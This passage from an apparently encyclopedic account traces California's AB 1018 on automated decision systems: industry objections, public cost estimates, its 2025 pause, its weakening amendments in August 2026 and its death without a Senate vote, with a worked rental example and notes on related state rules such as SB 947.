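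The coalition had a better example in staffing agencies, whose software may search thousands of résumés, including some from people who have not applied for anything. An agency cannot notify those people before the search, and explaining the result afterwards to everyone it passed over could mean sending thousands of notices a day. The committee did not address this directly, but it acknowledged a similar problem with appeals, since an employer cannot easily take back a job it has given to someone else. It responded that the deployer could refuse an appeal if it explained why.

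CalChamber wanted an exemption for businesses with up to 100 employees, and the small-business owners who signed the Connected Commerce Council's *CA AB 1018 SMB Sign On Letter* (2025) expected toolmakers to pass on their costs through higher prices. The committee replied that a start-up with few employees can build a system that judges many people, which is why the bill based its audit threshold on the number of people affected. That is a good reason to regulate small developers, but a less convincing one to regulate a small landlord or shop that only buys the software. After July, these businesses no longer faced routine audits, but they still had to provide notices, explanations and appeals, with penalties of up to $25,000 and no chance to correct a mistake first.

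Hospitals, Kaiser Permanente and Epic Systems, which sells health-care software, told lawmakers that the bill would harm patient care and raise costs. CalChamber pointed to algorithms inside MRI machines and formulas that estimate kidney function from a blood test, which often have no clinical alternative. It argued that patients who received notices about them might put off treatment. Removing the opt-out greatly weakened this objection, and the bill already exempted emergencies from the advance notice.

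Supporters replied that medical software can be biased too. Besides the hospital algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs, the committee described a tool that estimates whether a woman who has had a cesarean can safely give birth vaginally. A 2017 study found that the tool predicted lower success for Black and Latino women, and doctors performed more cesareans on them as a result. A patient who received a notice could not have detected that error, so the example is a better argument for testing medical software than for notifying patients.

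The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill imposed costs "well beyond" California's borders. Most state rules for products sold nationally do the same, and people elsewhere would also have benefited from better-tested systems. The sponsors did not answer the firm directly, but they argued in their letter that state protections mattered more because the federal government was pulling back from AI safeguards.

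CalChamber also claimed that the audit requirement went further than any other American law. That was largely right about its breadth, but New York City already required independent bias audits of hiring software. The coalition warned that very few qualified auditors existed. Bauer-Kahan conceded this by postponing the requirement to 2030, and she was carrying a separate bill, AB 1405, to create an enrollment process for auditors.

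### How much it would have cost the public

Bauer-Kahan had blamed the failure of AB 331 on its cost, and by 2025 she had removed most of the cost she meant. The Civil Rights Department, which had wanted at least 45 employees for AB 331, expected to ask for eight. The new dispute was over what public bodies would have to spend as users of software. The Senate Appropriations Committee collected their estimates, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses repeated in September:

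| Public body | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Local agencies | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year |
| State agencies together | Possibly hundreds of millions a year |
| Judicial Council | Likely hundreds of millions a year |
| University of California's health system | $42 million once, then about $24 million a year |
| Twelve health and human services departments | Low millions to low tens of millions a year |
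| State Water Board | Likely millions a year |
| Department of Justice | $2.5 million or less |
| Civil Rights Department | About $2 million a year |
| State Controller | About $1.4 million a year at first, then $761,000 |

In a September alert to senators, CalChamber (2025) reported that the bill would cost the state nearly $80 million at four of these bodies alone. The University of California accounts for $66 million of that total, which combines one-time and yearly costs.

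A 2023 law required the California Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated system that state agencies used or planned to use. In May 2025, CalMatters reported that the department had found none, despite past evidence of such systems. Bauer-Kahan said in August that the cost estimates surprised her, because CalMatters' reporting had indicated that state agencies did not use such systems widely.

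The two findings conflict only over state agencies, because the inventory did not cover counties and so offers no evidence against the estimate for local government. Different definitions explain part of the gap for state agencies. The inventory covered systems whose decisions have "a legal or similarly significant effect", while AB 1018 covered those whose decisions have any material effect on the cost, terms, quality or accessibility of a service.

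The rest of the gap probably comes from how agencies classify their own software. The state prison department reported that it used no automated decision systems and expected no immediate costs. But it also listed several tools it does use, including COMPAS, which assesses prisoners' needs, and another that scores their risk of reoffending. It warned of a significant cost if the bill applied to them. An agency can report no systems in an inventory and still estimate a high cost if it reads the definition more broadly for the estimate.

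The estimates were also partly out of date. The estimate for state agencies included the cost of offering an opt-out, which Bauer-Kahan had removed from the bill a month before the Appropriations hearing. The health and human services departments attributed part of their estimate to generative AI in their existing tools, and the Department of Finance was worried about a pilot that used generative AI to analyze bills. The September 5 amendments may have exempted both uses, but the September 9 floor analysis did not revise the figures.

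The courts gave the most specific numbers. The Judicial Council of California estimated in its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) that compliance would cost $200 million to $300 million a year. Without funding, it expected to stop using its tools, which would create extra work costing $120 million to more than $200 million a year. The tools it named were the risk assessments that judges consult before releasing defendants, those that help classify sex offenders, and MyCitations, an online service that lets low-income drivers ask for lower traffic fines.

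The alert does not break these sums down, and the bill did not ban any of the tools. The council feared that the tools' developers, among them universities, nonprofits and the state of Virginia, had too little financial incentive to comply. That was a serious problem because some California laws require courts to use particular tools. But the council had to publish yearly data on the outcomes and possible biases of its pretrial tools, so it already had some of the evidence an assessment would need. And if abandoning the tools costs less than complying, the lower range is the better estimate of what the state would have spent. The council asked senators to exclude the courts and their developers entirely, and was still asking on September 12.

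The totals are therefore poor evidence of what AB 1018 would have cost, though they show that many public bodies feared it. The Senate Appropriations Committee passed the bill unchanged despite these totals, a year after it had narrowed AB 2930 to employment.

### The pause of September 12 and 13

AB 1018 was ready for a Senate vote from September 8. On September 12, Bauer-Kahan announced that she would hold it until 2026. The Senate moved it to the inactive file on September 13 at the request of Senator Scott Wiener, who had voted for it in the Judiciary Committee. Unlike AB 2930, the bill survived, because 2025 was the first year of a two-year session.

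In her office's *1018 Legislative Update*, Bauer-Kahan attributed the pause to "additional stakeholder engagement and productive conversations with the Governor's office". She called the pause a commitment to getting the legislation right and said the bill had strong support in both houses. The Assembly vote supports her claim about that house, but only committees had voted in the Senate, where the bill needed 21 votes.

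Samantha Gordon of TechEquity told CalMatters that the bill had a path to passage and that the purpose of the pause was to work with Governor Gavin Newsom. She also said that more lobbyists had tried to kill it that week than she had seen for any other AI bill. TechNet, whose members include Apple, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, had run video advertisements against it. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has audited algorithms for discrimination, also saw corporate influence in the delay. Bloomberg Law reported that night, in *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025), that the industry's concerns "helped scuttle" the measure.

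These accounts are compatible, since Bauer-Kahan and Gordon explain what they hoped to gain by waiting and Bloomberg describes the pressure that made waiting attractive. The accounts don't settle whether Bauer-Kahan was short of votes in the Senate or feared a veto. Gordon's account suggests she feared a veto, because a sponsor confident of passage has little reason to wait unless the governor might veto the bill.

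Newsom's role is mostly unknown. Both women confirmed that talks with his office were part of the plan, but neither said what he wanted changed or whether he had threatened a veto. His record gave them some reason for caution. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 892, which would have set standards for the automated systems that state agencies buy, partly because he expected delays and "higher expenses for critical projects". AB 1018 covered many more systems, and state agencies had just predicted that it would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

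## The return of AB 1018 in August 2026 and its death without a vote

AB 1018 stayed on the Senate's inactive file for more than eleven months. On August 21, 2026, ten days before the session's deadline, the Senate took it off the file and amended it. The bill was ready for a vote on August 24, but on August 28 the Senate amended it again, which sent it back a step in the process. It was ready for a vote again on August 30, but the session ended without one.

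### What the August amendments removed

The August 21 amendments removed the duty to test systems by striking the annual impact assessments, the developers' audits due to start in 2030 and the Attorney General's right to demand an assessment. The last two versions of AB 1018 were the only versions of Bauer-Kahan's bills since March 2023 that did not require anyone to assess a system for its effects on protected groups. A developer would only have had to give deployers instructions for each approved use, tell them whether and when they could adjust the system by training it on more data, and supply any technical information they needed to comply.

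The August text still required notices, but it no longer required anyone to check for bias before people were harmed. The need for such checks had been part of Bauer-Kahan's case for AB 331. People cannot detect an error like the hospital algorithm's from a notice.

The same amendments shortened the list of consequential decisions by removing utilities, internet access, family planning, child protection, criminal justice, legal services, elections, public accommodations and government penalties. The list still covered employment, education, housing, health care, financial services, insurance and access to government benefits. Removing criminal justice excluded the pretrial and sentencing tools that the Judicial Council had been most worried about.

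Health care stayed on the list, but the bill now exempted organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, from every duty except a general notice. This exemption didn't apply when they were making decisions about employment or a patient's eligibility for financial help. The bill also exempted medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration, and on August 28 the Senate added exemptions for laboratory tests and drug manufacturing. Lenders could rely on the notices that federal credit law already requires, if those contained the same information.

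The 2025 version would have covered a program like Michigan's, but the August 2026 amendments excluded it. The August 21 amendments removed the assignment of penalties by government from the bill, and the August 28 amendments exempted any system whose sole purpose is to detect or respond to fraud.

The August 28 amendments also let only the Attorney General sue to enforce the bill. Under the version from a week earlier, local public attorneys, the Civil Rights Department and, for workplace decisions, the Labor Commissioner could sue too.

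### A rental application under the last text

The August 28 text, which CalMatters reproduces, is easiest to follow through an example. A property company with 40 employees uses software that scores applicants on their income, rental history and eviction records, and it refuses an applicant with a low score. (If the company had looked only at an ordinary consumer credit score, that alone would have created no duties.)

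Before deciding, the company has to give notice that it uses such a system and explain how applicants can find out what kinds of characteristics the system measures, where the data come from and whom to contact. A general notice on its website is enough, so some applicants might not see it.

After the refusal, the company has 30 days to send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's role in it. The letter must also explain how to ask for more. If the applicant asks, the company has 30 business days to provide the details, including:

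- the characteristics the software measured and the sources of the data
- any factors that weighed disproportionately on the result
- what the output looked like and how the company used it
- whether a person reviewed the output or the decision
- how to correct wrong data and appeal

The August 21 version required all of this in the first letter. Under the version from a week later, the applicant had to request it, including the explanation of the rights to correct and appeal.

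Suppose the details include an eviction of someone else with the same name. The applicant sends proof, and the company has 30 business days to respond. If the correction would change the outcome, the company has another 30 days to correct the decision "if feasible". If it has already let the apartment, it can explain why it cannot reverse the decision and offer to delete the applicant's data.

The bill set nearly the same timetable for appeals but left out the words "if feasible". So a company that lost an appeal after renting the apartment to someone else would have had to rectify a decision it could no longer reverse, and the bill gave no guidance on how. The company might have had to offer another apartment.

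If the company used all the time it was allowed and the applicant answered every letter immediately, the process would take nearly five months. Few people can wait that long for a home. The company had to offer the chance to correct and appeal "within 30 business days", but the text does not specify when that period starts. If it started with the refusal, it could end before the applicant received the details needed to find the mistake.

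The applicant could not sue under AB 1018. If a violation seemed fixable, the Attorney General would have to notify the company and give it 60 days to fix the problem before asking a court for an order, legal fees and a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. The Attorney General would not have to offer this chance for knowing or repeat violations, and companies would lose the right to it on January 1, 2030. The bill does not specify whether each applicant counts as a separate violation. If so, a company that sent no explanations to ten rejected applicants would risk a penalty of up to $250,000.

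All of these penalties were for procedural failures. A landlord who sent every letter on time and decided every appeal honestly would have complied, even if the software systematically underrated one group of renters. Those renters could still have sued under existing civil-rights law, where the landlord's compliance with AB 1018 would have been relevant evidence but not decisive. But without the assessments, the renters would have had less evidence of their own.

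A landlord with 25 or fewer employees would have owed the notice and the explanation, but not the chance to correct or appeal. The August 28 amendments added that threshold.

AB 1018 also left a gap for job applicants, because employers would not have had to send them an explanation when software sorted résumés by genuine requirements of the job. This exception addressed staffing agencies' complaint that they would have to write to thousands of people a day. Rejected applicants would still have had the rights to correct their data and appeal, but nobody would have been required to tell them, because the explanation was how people were supposed to learn of those rights.

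### What opponents still wanted

In CCIA's *FLOOR ALERT*, the business coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce urged senators to vote no on AB 1018. The alert is undated, but the coalition's complaints fit the August 21 version of the bill, and the August 28 amendments met two of its demands.

| What the coalition wanted | The August 28 text |
|---|---|
| Only high-risk tools that replace human decision-makers | Not granted: the bill still covered tools that "assist or replace" human judgment |
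| No notices before or after use, and no rights to correct or appeal | Mostly refused: the notices became shorter, and small deployers no longer had to offer correction or appeal |
| Enforcement by the Attorney General alone | Granted |
| A 60-day right to cure | Granted until 2030, except for knowing or repeated violations |
| A ban on local rules | Not granted |
| More exemptions for types of tools and outcomes | Partly granted, notably for fraud detection, laboratories and drug manufacturing |
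| Only larger businesses | Partly granted, for correction and appeal |

Bauer-Kahan had dropped a narrower ban on local rules from AB 331 in 2023. Under the last text of AB 1018, federal law would have prevailed where the two conflicted, but local governments could still have set their own rules, so a company operating in several California cities could have faced different rules in each.

The coalition called the bill's scope its main concern but won little on it. The bill still covered tools that merely informed a manager, but the amendments reduced the cost of this broad scope by limiting most duties to decisions that went against someone. The coalition replied that companies would still have to identify their systems, work out which decisions triggered the law, change their computer systems and train staff. These costs are real, and a business would have to bear some of them before it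 knew whether any decision would go against someone. The alert gives no figures for them.

The coalition also cited Colorado as a warning, arguing that the state had rushed its 2024 law, had to replace it with SB 26-189 and was still working out the details through rulemaking two years later. It claimed that AB 1018 "takes the same approach".

If that refers to the 2024 law, the comparison is weak, because that law was built on a duty of reasonable care and on impact assessments, and AB 1018 had neither by August 21. If it refers to SB 26-189, the coalition has a better argument, because California would have been adopting an approach that no state had yet tried. That is a reason to wait for Colorado's results, but not evidence that the approach fails. The coalition was also selective about Colorado, since it urged California to follow the state's model of enforcement by the Attorney General,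 with a chance to cure violations first. The August 28 amendments moved AB 1018 toward that model.

The Orange County Business Council also remained opposed, although it called the changes "meaningful improvements" in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). It objected to adding more state rules to existing privacy and employment law, and thought the uncertainty would discourage businesses, especially small and midsize ones, from adopting new technology.

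*Late-Night Votes and Last-Minute Deals*, an account for the California State Association of Counties (Sankus, 2026), reports that counties objected to AB 1018 because they would still have been deployers when they decided who could receive public benefits. They expected high compliance costs and an appeals process that duplicated their own. The association had become neutral on SB 951, a bill about jobs lost to technology, after its author removed a reporting duty for public employers, but AB 1018's amendments did not persuade it to do the same.

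### The last two days

AB 1018 died in the Senate, although Sankus wrote that it failed to leave the Assembly before the midnight deadline and died on the floor there. The Assembly had passed the bill in June 2025, and the action history published alongside the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reports shows it on the Senate floor from August 21, with no entry after August 30. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* also records that it failed to pass the Senate. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026), which covers August 31 and September 1, lists no action on it.

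In 2024 and 2025, a senator moved Bauer-Kahan's bill to the inactive file, and Bauer-Kahan explained why. The record for August 2026 contains no such motion, and neither she nor the Senate's leaders are known to have publicly explained the lack of a vote.

The state constitution generally requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a house passes it. Because AB 1018 was amended on August 28, only August 31 was left for the Senate to vote on it and the Assembly to agree to the changes. The Legislature finished its work on September 1, but it could go past the August 31 deadline only for a few bills with urgency clauses, which need a two-thirds majority.

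However, one day could be enough for both votes. On August 31, the Senate voted 29–10 to pass another Bauer-Kahan bill, on technology to stop people from 3D-printing guns, and the Assembly agreed to the Senate's changes the same day. The deadline left AB 1018 no margin for delay, but it does not explain why the Senate took up other bills and not this one.

AB 1018 may also have lacked the 21 votes it needed in the Senate. That same day, 28 senators voted for final passage of SB 947, a bill on automated decisions about workers, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026). A majority clearly supported regulating some of these systems. But SB 947 dealt only with employers, while AB 1018 also affected landlords, insurers and lenders, so some of the 28 may not have supported it.

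The third possibility is a veto. Bauer-Kahan had paused the bill in 2025 partly to negotiate with Governor Newsom's office, and nothing public shows whether those talks produced the August amendments or an agreement to sign. The bill sat untouched for most of the year and returned on the last day for such amendments. This may have been the result of a late deal or a final attempt without one, and the evidence does not favor either.

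AB 1018 cannot be revived because the two-year session is over. A successor would be a new bill and would have to pass both houses in the session that opens in December 2026. It would go to a different governor, since Newsom's final term ends in January 2027. It is not yet clear whether Bauer-Kahan will carry such a bill. In 2026 she did get a related bill through the Legislature to create a registry of AI auditors, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, a press report on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office. By then AB 1018 no longer required anyone to hire an auditor.

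### The narrower rules California adopted

While Bauer-Kahan's bills were failing, California adopted three sets of rules that cover parts of the same ground.

The Civil Rights Council's employment regulations took effect on October 1, 2025. They forbid employers to use automated systems that result in discrimination and require employers to keep records, as CCIA reported. They apply well beyond hiring, including to tools that evaluate performance. CCIA complained that their definition of an automated system could cover almost any computation used in an employment decision. Its allies made much the same objection to AB 1018.

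The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decisions took effect on January 1, 2026, and businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply. A business that uses software for significant decisions, including those about housing, must give people notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. But the regulations cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which is close to the limit the Chamber wanted in AB 1018. They also apply only to businesses subject to the state's privacy law, and not to public agencies. The rejected renter would benefit only if the landlord was large enough and had let the software decide without real human involvement.

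SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act of 2026", covers people who already have a job. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote it after Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 947*, 2026). Newsom signed it and AB 1883, on workplace surveillance, by the September 30, 2026 deadline. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) and *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describe the package.

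The law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. No other state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). An employer that relies primarily on a system must have a person corroborate its output, tell the worker about its use and, on request, describe the worker's data used in the decision. Employers also may not use a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against them for it.

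SB 947 is stricter than the last version of AB 1018 on one point. It bans employers from firing someone on a system's output alone, which AB 1018 would have allowed as long as the employer sent the notices and heard any appeal. But the ban does not cover hiring, and the law gives no rights to renters, borrowers or people applying for public benefits.
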